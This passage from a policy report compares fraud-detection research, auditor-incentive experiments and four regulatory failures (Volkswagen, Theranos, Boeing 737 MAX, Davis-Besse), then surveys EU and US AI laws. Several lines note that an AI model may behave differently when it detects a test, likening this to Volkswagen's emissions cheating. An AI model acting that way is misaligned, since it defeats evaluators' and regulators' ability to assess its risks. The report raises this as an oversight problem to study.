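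In Givati's model, described earlier, large rewards may tempt people to make false reports. Dyck and colleagues checked for this and found that a smaller share of shareholder suits were frivolous in healthcare than in other industries. This is mildly reassuring, but they counted weak lawsuits by shareholders, not weak tips from employees, and a regulator could receive hundreds of useless tips without any of them leading to a lawsuit.

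In 82 per cent of cases where employees gave their names, they said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties in retaliation. This figure may understate the danger, because people who expected worse may have kept quiet and so do not appear in the data.

Auditors who want to keep a client also have a good reason not to expose its fraud. Half of the 16 auditors who revealed a fraud lost the client at around that time, compared with 15 per cent of auditors when someone else outside management revealed it. The normal rate at large companies was 5 per cent a year. The auditors who revealed a fraud also did not win significantly more new clients.

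In July 2002, after the collapse of Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It stopped audit firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audit and moved the power to hire and fire them from managers to independent directors. Before the Act, auditors revealed 7 of the 114 frauds exposed by sources outside management (6 per cent). Afterwards they revealed 9 of 38 (24 per cent). The Act may not explain the whole increase, because several other reforms came in at about the same time and the fall of Enron's own auditor had frightened other auditors. But auditors had seemed almost useless and became one of the main sources within a couple of years, which shows that a channel's record can change.

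Employees' share fell over the same period, from 18 to 13 per cent, even though the Act gave them new protection and required companies to set up an anonymous channel for concerns about accounting. The numbers are too small to show that better auditing had begun to replace insiders. Employees revealed 5 of the 38 later cases, and two more would have kept their share at 18 per cent. Their share can also fall because someone else reveals a fraud first, even if employees know and report as much as before.

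### The frauds that stay hidden

All these percentages cover only frauds that somebody exposed. If employees expose most crude frauds and nobody exposes subtle ones, employees will look more effective than they are, and nobody could detect the error from a list of known cases.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms and audited about a fifth of America's large public companies, including Enron. It collapsed after Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Its other clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to check the books carefully. Journalists and short sellers also searched these companies for similar fraud.

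The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. No company could have behaved better in anticipation of the extra scrutiny, because nobody foresaw it.

Two assumptions turn this comparison into an estimate. One is that Andersen's clients had been no more and no less likely to cheat than other companies. The other is that, after the collapse, all of their cheating came to light. If both hold, the underlying rate of fraud cancels out:

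share of fraud normally detected = rate of revealed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of revealed fraud at former Andersen clients

For example, if fraud is found at 3 in 100 former Andersen clients but only 1 in 100 other companies, the other companies presumably have two more undetected cases per 100. Normal scrutiny would then detect a third of all fraud.

The share of misconduct that normal scrutiny detects depends on how the researchers define misconduct. They estimate it at 29 per cent for securities fraud that auditors expose, 34 per cent for accounting errors (other than clerical slips) that force a company to correct its published accounts, 47 per cent for securities fraud in general and 52 per cent for accounting misconduct that leads to SEC enforcement. Their best single estimate is 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. It combines the first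 two measures, because new auditors were most likely to uncover those problems. On that estimate, about one in ten large public companies commits securities fraud in an average year.

Dyck and colleagues tested the assumption that Andersen's clients were as honest as everyone else's, which seems odd given how the firm ended. Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse on any of eight measures of actual or suspected misconduct from 1998 to 2000. The researchers also compared frauds that came to light from 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded, and again found no significant difference.

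Some former Andersen clients must have kept their secrets even then, so the assumption that everything came to light is surely too strong. In that case, normal scrutiny detects less than a third of fraud. The same is true if the scandals led people to look harder at every company, since this would have narrowed the gap in detection between former Andersen clients and other companies. However, the definition of fraud may make the estimate of undetected fraud too high, because a company that has to correct its accounts has not necessarily committed fraud. When the measure is securities fraud in general, about half goes undetected instead of two-thirds.

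Combining both studies gives a rough estimate of how many frauds each source reveals. If 33 of every 100 frauds come to light, and those 33 divide in the same proportions as the 216 known cases, then managers and boards reveal about 10, employees 4, industry regulators 3, auditors 2 or 3, and the SEC 1 or 2. The press, investors and others reveal the rest. The two studies define fraud differently, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But employees and auditors each miss well over 90 of the 100, and the difference between them is small by comparison. In the two-channel formula, p and q are both small, so neither channel comes close to making the other unnecessary.

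The Andersen case is also evidence of how much outside scrutiny can uncover. Most of the people who worked at these companies in 2002 had presumably worked there in 2000, but either nobody had noticed the frauds or nobody had told. The biggest change was the attention from outside, including a new auditor with no old mistakes to cover up. Some employees may also have become more willing to talk after Enron, so outside scrutiny may not explain every case. But a government that relied on employees alone would have missed many of these frauds for years.

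### Tips and hotlines

A more widely quoted set of statistics comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body whose members investigate people who defraud their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. According to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed more than a fifth of all cases. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that tips were almost three times as likely to uncover a fraud as internal audits, the next most common method, which puts internal audits at about 15 per cent.

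These proportions hardly change from one edition to the next. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) also attributes 43 per cent of detections to tips. Employees supplied 52 per cent of those tips, customers 21 per cent and vendors 11 per cent. In an older edition described by The American Genius, external audits caught only 3 per cent of frauds, compared with 7 per cent discovered by accident.

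Most external audits are not a search for theft. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of one of the largest accounting firms, who described an audit as a check on the accuracy of financial statements, "based on information that the company itself provides". The median loss in the 2026 cases was $104,000. A loss of that size would make no visible difference to a large company's accounts, so an external auditor could do the job well and never see it.

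The ACFE's cases also differ from the ones that worry critics of AI companies. When a clerk steals from an employer, the employer is the victim, and the manager who receives the tip usually wants the clerk caught. But a tip about a manager who cuts safety tests short may go to that same manager. The ACFE's figures are therefore a better guide to problems the company itself would like to stop, such as a contractor copying a model's files to sell them, than to misconduct by the people in charge. The sample also excludes frauds that no examiner investigated.

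Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied what happens when employees report to their own company. A firm that runs internal reporting systems gave them data on nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The reports included complaints of false accounting, harassment, theft and unsafe workplaces.

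Companies whose staff make more use of internal whistleblowing systems may face less legal trouble. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by Stubben and Welch, summarises an earlier version of their study, with data from over 900 companies. They measured how actively each company's staff used the system, partly by the number of reports. An increase in use of one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ) went with 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 8.9 per cent less money paid in settlements. Over three years the differences grew to 6.9 per cent and 20.4 per cent. The anti-corruption centre U4 notes in *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms* that the published article also links more reports to fewer and smaller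 government fines.

Stubben and Welch think that internal reports let managers deal with problems early. Another explanation is that good managers both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, in which case installing a hotline at a badly run company would achieve little. Their data also fit this explanation, because companies with weaker governance or signs of manipulated accounts used their systems less. The researchers did not find that active use led to more reports to regulators. Either the companies had solved the problems, or nobody took the unsolved ones to regulators.

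A regulator who sees only the number of reports to an AI company's hotline cannot tell whether a year without a safety report means that nothing went wrong or that staff do not trust the system.

### Who pays the auditor

Records of past cases are a poor guide to what a new inspection programme would do, because inspectors go where they expect trouble. A simple comparison would then show that inspected companies pollute more than the rest, which could make inspections appear to cause pollution. An experiment avoids this by choosing at random which companies to inspect, so that the inspected and uninspected groups are similar at the start.

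One of the most useful experiments took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The factory chose the auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers changed the auditors' working conditions:

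- They assigned auditors to factories at random, so that a factory could not shop around for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund instead of letting the factory pay.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors had been reporting what their customers wanted. They reported that only 7 per cent of the factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new conditions, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the dirtiest made most of the cuts.

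The regulator got honest information without a whistleblower by changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors. This supports the view that better oversight can replace insiders for some problems. The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced nearly all of them together. It also depended on repeat measurements, such as a second reading from the same chimney, so the method would not work for an event that cannot be repeated, such as a meeting in which a manager pressed an engineer to leave out a bad result.

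### More inspections

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment in Gujarat, which tested whether the regulator simply needed to visit factories more often. The researchers followed 960 factories and roughly doubled the number of inspections at half of them. The extra visits went to factories in that half at random, whether or not the regulator suspected anything.

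Inspectors cited more violations, but the regulator seldom followed up with serious penalties, and the factories complied only slightly more. The researchers suggest that the visits went to the wrong factories. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to pollute most. Some of these could receive ten visits a year, while half of all factories received less than one. Random visits found fewer of the extreme polluters that the regulator was prepared to punish.

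The researchers fitted a mathematical model to the experiment and estimated that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate depends on the model as well as the randomized comparison, so it is less certain than the finding that extra visits had little effect. But if it is roughly right, knowing where to look mattered more than doubling the number of visits. Gujarat's regulator could judge where to look from its experience of each factory. A new AI regulator would have little such experience, and tips from employees are one way to make up for that.

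Random inspections can still work. California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Relative to the others, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent and injury costs by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or drove companies out of business.

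Random visits may have helped more in California than in Gujarat because California's agency chose sites at random only within industries it already knew to be dangerous, so its visits were partly targeted. In Gujarat, many of the worst polluters were already receiving visits, so extra ones had less effect. The penalties may also have mattered. Comparing the experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because the countries, hazards and agencies all differ.

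The California study measured injuries rather than the number of dangers inspectors found. This is a strength if the aim is to prevent harm, since an employer who fixes a machine the week before a visit has made the workplace safer without any inspector knowing. But injury data can't show whether an employee would have reported the machine.

### How far the findings apply to AI companies

The evidence about auditors' incentives should apply well to AI evaluators, because an evaluator who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to please it. The American auditors who lost clients after exposing fraud and the Gujarati auditors who understated factories' pollution faced the same pressure. A government could copy parts of the Gujarat remedy by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on the industry. Random assignment would be harder, because there are few evaluators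 with the right skills and few companies to assign them to.

Repeat measurements would work for some AI tests, since a second team could run the same questions on the same version of a model and compare the scores. But a low score on a test of hacking ability may only mean that the team failed to bring out the model's full ability, so a difference between two scores does not show which is right. The model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Pollution has an agreed unit and a legal limit, but researchers still disagree about how to measure many of the dangers of AI and how much danger is acceptable.

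The percentages from fraud research do not carry over to AI companies. Fraud leaves financial records, and invented profits eventually have to be reconciled with the money in the bank. Some people are also paid to look for fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 20 per cent in the two days around the exposure of a fraud, so short sellers can profit from studying a suspicious company. Short sellers and financial analysts revealed 43 of the 152 frauds, but they have much less to work with if a company's shares do not trade publicly. Even at a publicly traded company, a dangerous ability in an unreleased model might never show up in the accounts.

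Few frauds are possible without several employees knowing, as Dyck and colleagues point out, and these employees learn of the fraud without having to investigate. The same should be true when an AI company breaks a promise or hides a test result, so employees should be at least as important in uncovering that kind of wrongdoing. But someone still has to look for hazards that nobody has noticed.

There are only a few frontier companies, so their regulator, unlike one that oversees thousands of factories, could visit all of them or station staff there permanently. It would still have to decide where to look inside each company, and the lesson from Gujarat would apply to that decision. Inspectors who open files at random may find little more than a group half the size that knows which team to ask.

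Measuring whether inspections reduce harm will be much harder for AI than it was in California, where injuries were common enough to compare two groups of about 400 workplaces. The worst accidents feared from AI have not happened, and a safety programme that made them half as likely would look the same for years as one that did nothing. Counting smaller incidents might help, but reports can rise because safety got worse or because people became more willing to report, as with the hotlines.

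A regulator could, however, use the idea behind the Andersen study to estimate how many problems it misses. Each year it could pick some internal AI projects at random, examine them far more thoroughly than usual, and compare the problems it finds with those known from similar projects under normal supervision. If the thorough examinations found three times as many problems per project, normal supervision, including tips, would be catching at most a third of the problems.

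## Four safety failures in regulated industries

Official inquiries can show what happened in the years when some people already knew about a problem, because investigators can read internal emails and question witnesses. Fraud statistics record only who finally exposed it. Volkswagen, Theranos, Boeing and the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant each had a regulator with the power to halt its sales or operations. Insiders at all four saw signs of trouble years before the public did, but the reasons for the delay differed.

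### Volkswagen's diesel engines

A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new model in the United States, and a separate approval to sell it in California. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board could test cars, question the company and refuse approval. In their standard laboratory test, a car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds.

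In 2006 managers at Volkswagen realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would meet strict new American limits on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers. Their engineers wrote software that recognised the official test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen accepted these facts as true in its 2017 plea agreement with the Department of Justice.

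Some employees who knew about the software objected, but only inside the company. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the software was a pure test-cheating function and that they could not use it in that form. That autumn, lower-level engineers took their objections to the manager in charge of engine development. At a meeting in November the manager told them to carry on and, in effect, not to get caught. Six years later, engineers investigating breakdowns told two other managers that the software was probably the cause. Both managers told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain it. The engineers then made the software better at recognising a test by having it check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel.

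Outsiders found the first solid evidence. Researchers at West Virginia University drove three cars on ordinary roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group. Two of the three, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. As the California regulator, working with the EPA, ran more tests and asked increasingly detailed questions, Volkswagen falsely blamed causes such as driving patterns and technical faults.

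The regulators threatened not to approve Volkswagen's 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, managers approved a script for a meeting with the California officials that would have concealed the cheating. The next day an employee disobeyed it and told the officials that some cars treated their emissions differently on the road. A manager formally admitted the cheating on 3 September, and the EPA announced it on 18 September, almost nine years after the engineers objected.

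The road tests showed that something was wrong, but the regulators learned why only 17 months later, when an insider told them. The insider spoke only after the regulators had measurements that Volkswagen could not explain and were withholding an approval it badly wanted. Until then, according to the statement of facts, no employee had told American regulators how the cars behaved.

The regulators did worse where they had no measurements of their own. In January 2015 the California regulator told Volkswagen that it would not approve new cars with a larger engine until Audi, the subsidiary that made the engine, confirmed that the cars did not have the same problem. Audi employees gave that assurance in March, and the regulator approved the cars the next day. The EPA announced in November that Volkswagen had cheated with those engines too.

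The right to read company records might not have solved this. When Volkswagen's lawyers were about to order staff to preserve documents, about 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of them. The company later recovered many of them.

The Volkswagen case is also the closest precedent for an AI model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, except that Volkswagen's engineers built the deception on purpose.

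### Theranos

Theranos was a California company that claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. It began offering the tests in pharmacies in September 2013. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories, could enter the company's laboratory, watch staff at work, read the records and revoke its certificate. But the Food and Drug Administration generally did not review tests that a laboratory had designed for its own use at that time, so no regulator had confirmed that the company's new devices worked.

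A state inspector visited Theranos's laboratory in December 2013. Former employees later said that managers showed the inspector the rooms with ordinary commercial machines but not the room with the company's own devices, which even an inspector with full legal access could miss if nobody mentioned it.

Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, two employees, did know about that room. They saw the devices fail quality checks and give inconsistent results. In March 2014 Shultz wrote under a false name to New York State's laboratory regulator about how Theranos handled proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends a laboratory samples to see whether it gets the right answers. An official replied that what he described would break the rules. Shultz also complained to the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, without success. He and Cheung left that spring, and the laboratory went on testing patients.

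Cheung wrote to CMS in September 2015, about 17 months after she left Theranos. Inspectors arrived within days and finished in November. In January 2016 CMS told the company that its laboratory had serious deficiencies, one of which put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos later voided two years of results from its own devices. In July CMS decided to revoke the laboratory's certificate and ban Holmes for two years from running a laboratory.

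Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of insiders and inspectors complementing each other. Cheung could not have forced Theranos to open its records, and the previous inspector had seen nothing alarming. The new inspectors also found more than she could have told them. The problem that put patients in immediate jeopardy was in blood-clotting test results from April to September 2015, after she had left.

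The effect of her letter is harder to judge. Inspectors normally visit laboratories about every two years, so a visit was due soon anyway. John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal had also been investigating the company for months, with help from Shultz and Cheung, and published his first article in October 2015. A routine inspection might have found the same faults a little later, or the company might have hidden its devices again.

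### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it. It can demand data from the manufacturer, refuse certification and ground aircraft already in service. But the law also lets it delegate much of the detailed checking to the manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing, these employees represented the FAA, but Boeing selected and paid them. They were in a similar position to the auditors in Gujarat who were paid by the factories they measured.

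The 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could set it off, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both cases a faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS.

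Boeing had early evidence that MCAS was dangerous. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share this with the FAA. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS would be vulnerable if a single sensor failed. According to AirInsight (2020), the committee concluded that Boeing either inadequately addressed internal concerns about MCAS or dismissed them.

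The delegated staff were supposed to report such concerns to the FAA, but they faced the ordinary risks of an employee even though they formally represented the regulator. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which a whistleblower gave to the committee, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA also received misleading information. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training a new aircraft requires. The pilots learned in November 2016 that MCAS could operate in a wider range of conditions than they had told the group, but they did not correct the record. One of them was the only person prosecutors charged, and a jury later acquitted him.

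Another insider, senior factory manager Ed Pierson, urged the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 to pause production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. Boeing did not pause it. His warning was about the factory, not MCAS, so even if he had sent it to the FAA right away, it might not have led anyone to the software.

The first crash revealed the problem, but the aircraft kept flying for more than four months. In November 2018 the FAA reminded pilots how to respond if the nose went down unexpectedly. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA now knew the risk and had the power to ground the aircraft, but it allowed flights to continue while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after most other countries had done so.

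The committee's summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), calls the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". The report may favour stricter regulation because Democratic staff wrote it (WHYY, *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*), but Boeing's own admissions support its account of withheld information.

### The Davis-Besse nuclear plant

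The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspectors working full-time at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and could order the plant to shut down if conditions posed an undue risk to the public. On 5 March 2002 workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a cracked tube and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to hold back the pressure, still kept the cooling water in.

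GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's audit office, reports that the corrosion went undetected for at least four years. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

The signs had been plentiful:

- From late 1998 to May 2001, workers had to clean boric acid, a chemical in the cooling water, off the air coolers 28 times. They had seldom needed to clean them before.
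- Filters in the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, sometimes had to be replaced daily. From May 1999 they collected fine rust, a sign that steel was corroding somewhere.
- The rate of unexplained leakage was several times its earlier level, although it stayed well below the legal limit of one gallon a minute.
- During a shutdown for refuelling in 2000, an official of FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, said he showed one of the inspectors photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid.

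That inspector did not remember the photographs, but told GAO that he would not have thought them significant at the time. The inspectors knew about most of these signs but not what they meant, and they assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the lid before restarting. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* adds that the senior inspector on site knew of deposits on the lid in 2000 but did not follow up or tell his supervisor. Other people at the NRC knew of tests in which leaking acid ate away up to four inches of steel a year, but this knowledge had not spread through the agency.

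The inspectors were also short of time. For about a year from November 1998 the plant had only one resident inspector, and for part of the period his superiors were busy with another plant that had worse problems. The NRC inspected FirstEnergy less because it considered the company a good performer, which made inspectors less likely to find evidence to the contrary.

Employees did not make up for the gap in oversight. As early as 1996, plant staff had recorded rusty deposits on the lid and noted that they could not inspect its centre. Some assumed that acid on such a hot lid would dry out and do little damage. The company had an ombudsman to receive employees' concerns, but the ombudsman's files contained no record of a complaint that workers had not fully cleaned the lid in 2000. Internal auditors praised the thoroughness of that cleaning after reading a report on it, without looking at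 the lid or the available video. In February 2001 the NRC examined how willing employees were to raise concerns and had only positive comments.

The NRC learned where to look at Davis-Besse by comparing it with other plants. Inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina in spring 2001 found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles. That August, the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next planned shutdown, in spring 2002. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant but then accepted a compromise date in mid-February 2002.

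FirstEnergy got this delay partly by deception. The company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the plant's safety, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The NRC separately fined the company $5.45 million, then the largest fine in the agency's history (NRC, 2006). Prosecutors also charged two former employees and a contractor with making false statements. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006) describes one of the accused as the case's "whistleblower", so a person the regulator needs as a source may also be a suspect.

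Even the inspection the NRC requested was meant to find cracked nozzles, not a hole in the lid. Workers found the hole when a nozzle they were repairing tipped to one side, which would have been impossible if solid steel had still surrounded it. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes this as a discovery "by chance", but the NRC deserves some credit, since the workers would not have been repairing the nozzle without the inspection.

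### How regulators combine the channels now

Nuclear and aviation regulators use more than one channel to learn about safety problems. The NRC still stations resident inspectors at operating plants, and normally moves them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the people they supervise. It also runs an allegation programme, through which anyone, including employees and contractors, can report a safety concern about a plant. Its staff judge how serious the concern is, then either investigate it themselves or ask the company to do so without naming the person who reported it. They tell that person what they found.

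The programme tries to protect people's identities but cannot guarantee secrecy, because a concern may be so specific that colleagues can guess who raised it. Resident inspectors help because they can look into a report without making an unusual visit.

After Davis-Besse, the NRC's task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency required plants to examine reactor lids more closely and trained its inspectors to recognise this kind of corrosion. GAO judged in 2004 that these changes made the same failure unlikely to recur, but that the NRC still lacked a good way to spot early signs of declining safety at a plant.

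The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew about mistakes and dangerous situations. The FAA pays for it, but NASA has run it since 1976 so that people do not have to report to the agency that could punish them. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before they share a report. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

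This arrangement reveals many small errors that no inspector would see and nobody would otherwise admit. It is less suited to accusing an employer of hiding something, because the FAA cannot easily ask an anonymous source follow-up questions. It also depends on what users of an aircraft can observe. Some American pilots filed reports about the 737 MAX in November 2018, including complaints about how little Boeing had told them. By then the first crash had already happened, and Boeing and the FAA had only just told pilots about MCAS.

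In December 2020, Congress made it illegal for supervisors at manufacturers of large airliners to interfere with employees who do certification work for the FAA. The FAA has also put more of its own inspectors in Boeing's factories since a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

### Comparing the four cases

| | Early warning inside the company | Regulator's main powers | What revealed the problem | Time from early warning to exposure |
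|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Engineers objected to the software in 2006 | Test cars and refuse approval | Independent road tests, then an employee's disclosure | About 9 years |
| Theranos | Laboratory staff saw unreliable results by early 2014 | Inspect the laboratory and revoke its certificate | A former employee's complaint, an inspection and press reports | About 2 years |
| Boeing 737 MAX | A test pilot struggled with MCAS in a simulator in 2012 | Demand data, refuse certification and ground aircraft | A fatal crash | About 6 years |
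| Davis-Besse | Staff recorded rusty deposits in 1996 | Inspect the plant daily and order a shutdown | Repairs during an inspection that the NRC had requested | About 6 years |

The times are only roughly comparable because the early warnings were so different. Volkswagen's engineers understood what their software did, whereas some of the staff at Davis-Besse misread what they saw. Better protection for whistleblowers might have helped at Volkswagen, but it could have done little for a Davis-Besse engineer who believed the deposits were harmless and needed someone to explain what rust on a reactor lid meant.

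Davis-Besse shows that permanent inspectors with wide powers can fail to recognise a serious danger, and Volkswagen shows that a secret many employees know can last for years. But the cases can't show how often either thing happens, because all four are famous failures. There is no congressional inquiry when a resident inspector spots a leak and the plant repairs it the same week, or when an engineer persuades her manager to drop deceptive software. Choosing only failures makes both inspectors and employees look worse than they are.

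These four cases also can't show which channel is better, since four others could have given a different impression. This section includes Theranos because former employees' complaints reached a regulator that acted, and Volkswagen because outside tests exposed the cheating.

Hindsight is another problem. Once investigators know about the hole in the lid, each clogged filter looks like an obvious clue, but inspectors at the time saw those filters among hundreds of other minor faults, most of which led to nothing. Interested parties also produced these accounts. The NRC's task force was investigating its own agency, and lawyers for Volkswagen and the government negotiated the statement of facts.

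Finally, nobody can rerun these events without the resident inspectors or without the employees' reports. To learn how much each contributes, researchers would need to compare many plants or companies, including those where nothing went wrong.

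## What the law lets governments learn about AI companies

Most AI regulators have narrower powers than those that oversaw Volkswagen, Theranos, Boeing and Davis-Besse. Most AI laws require a company to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and summarise its own risk assessments. Officials therefore learn mainly what the company has noticed and chosen to write down, although the European Union can now demand more.

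### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). The company must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, they must submit their first report of an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

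These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now:

- demand documents and other information from the company
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or it needs to investigate a systemic risk
- order the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model
- fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

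The Commission has since issued its first binding information requests. It can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer, even if it never proves that the model was dangerous. This makes lying riskier, but the Commission still has to know which questions to ask.

As with the EPA's tests of Volkswagen's cars, evaluating a model may reveal little if the model behaves differently during a test.

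### California, New York and Illinois

Most of the requirements in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are nearly identical. The main ones apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including those from their own use of their models. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, they must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new model before releasing it.

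| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | The Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
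| What officials receive about a purely internal model | A general safety framework and incident reports | Quarterly risk summaries and incident reports | Quarterly risk summaries and incident reports |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The state fines are small for companies of this size. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company $600 million. Bad publicity may worry a company more than a state fine, but only if the public hears of the violation.

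New York also requires companies to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years. California has no register, so its officials have to work out for themselves which companies the law covers. A register could help officials find a well-funded new company that has released nothing, though they don't need one to find a well-known company like OpenAI. New York's register lists only the companies, not the models they use internally.

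Neither state has a way to verify what companies report, but Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor with good access could compare a company's summary with the test results behind it. The experiment with factories in Gujarat suggests that the value of these audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

### Models that never leave the company

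The version of a model that a company uses internally can be riskier than the version it sells. Staff often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with requests that the public version would refuse. An internal model may also have permission to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* examines how EU, California and New York laws, and one federal bill, dealt with internal models as of January 2026.

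Many of the duties begin only when a company releases a model. California and New York define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company does not have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use. Under both laws, a company is expected to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines that word. If 30 engineers try a new model for two weeks and 2,000 employees depend on it three months later, the company in practice decides when the use became extensive.

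The EU's rules seem broader, but nobody has tested them. The AI Act covers a system that a company puts into service "for own use", which could include an AI company using its own model to write software. The Act exempts systems built and used only for scientific research, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that the exemption should not cover a model that speeds up the development of commercial products.

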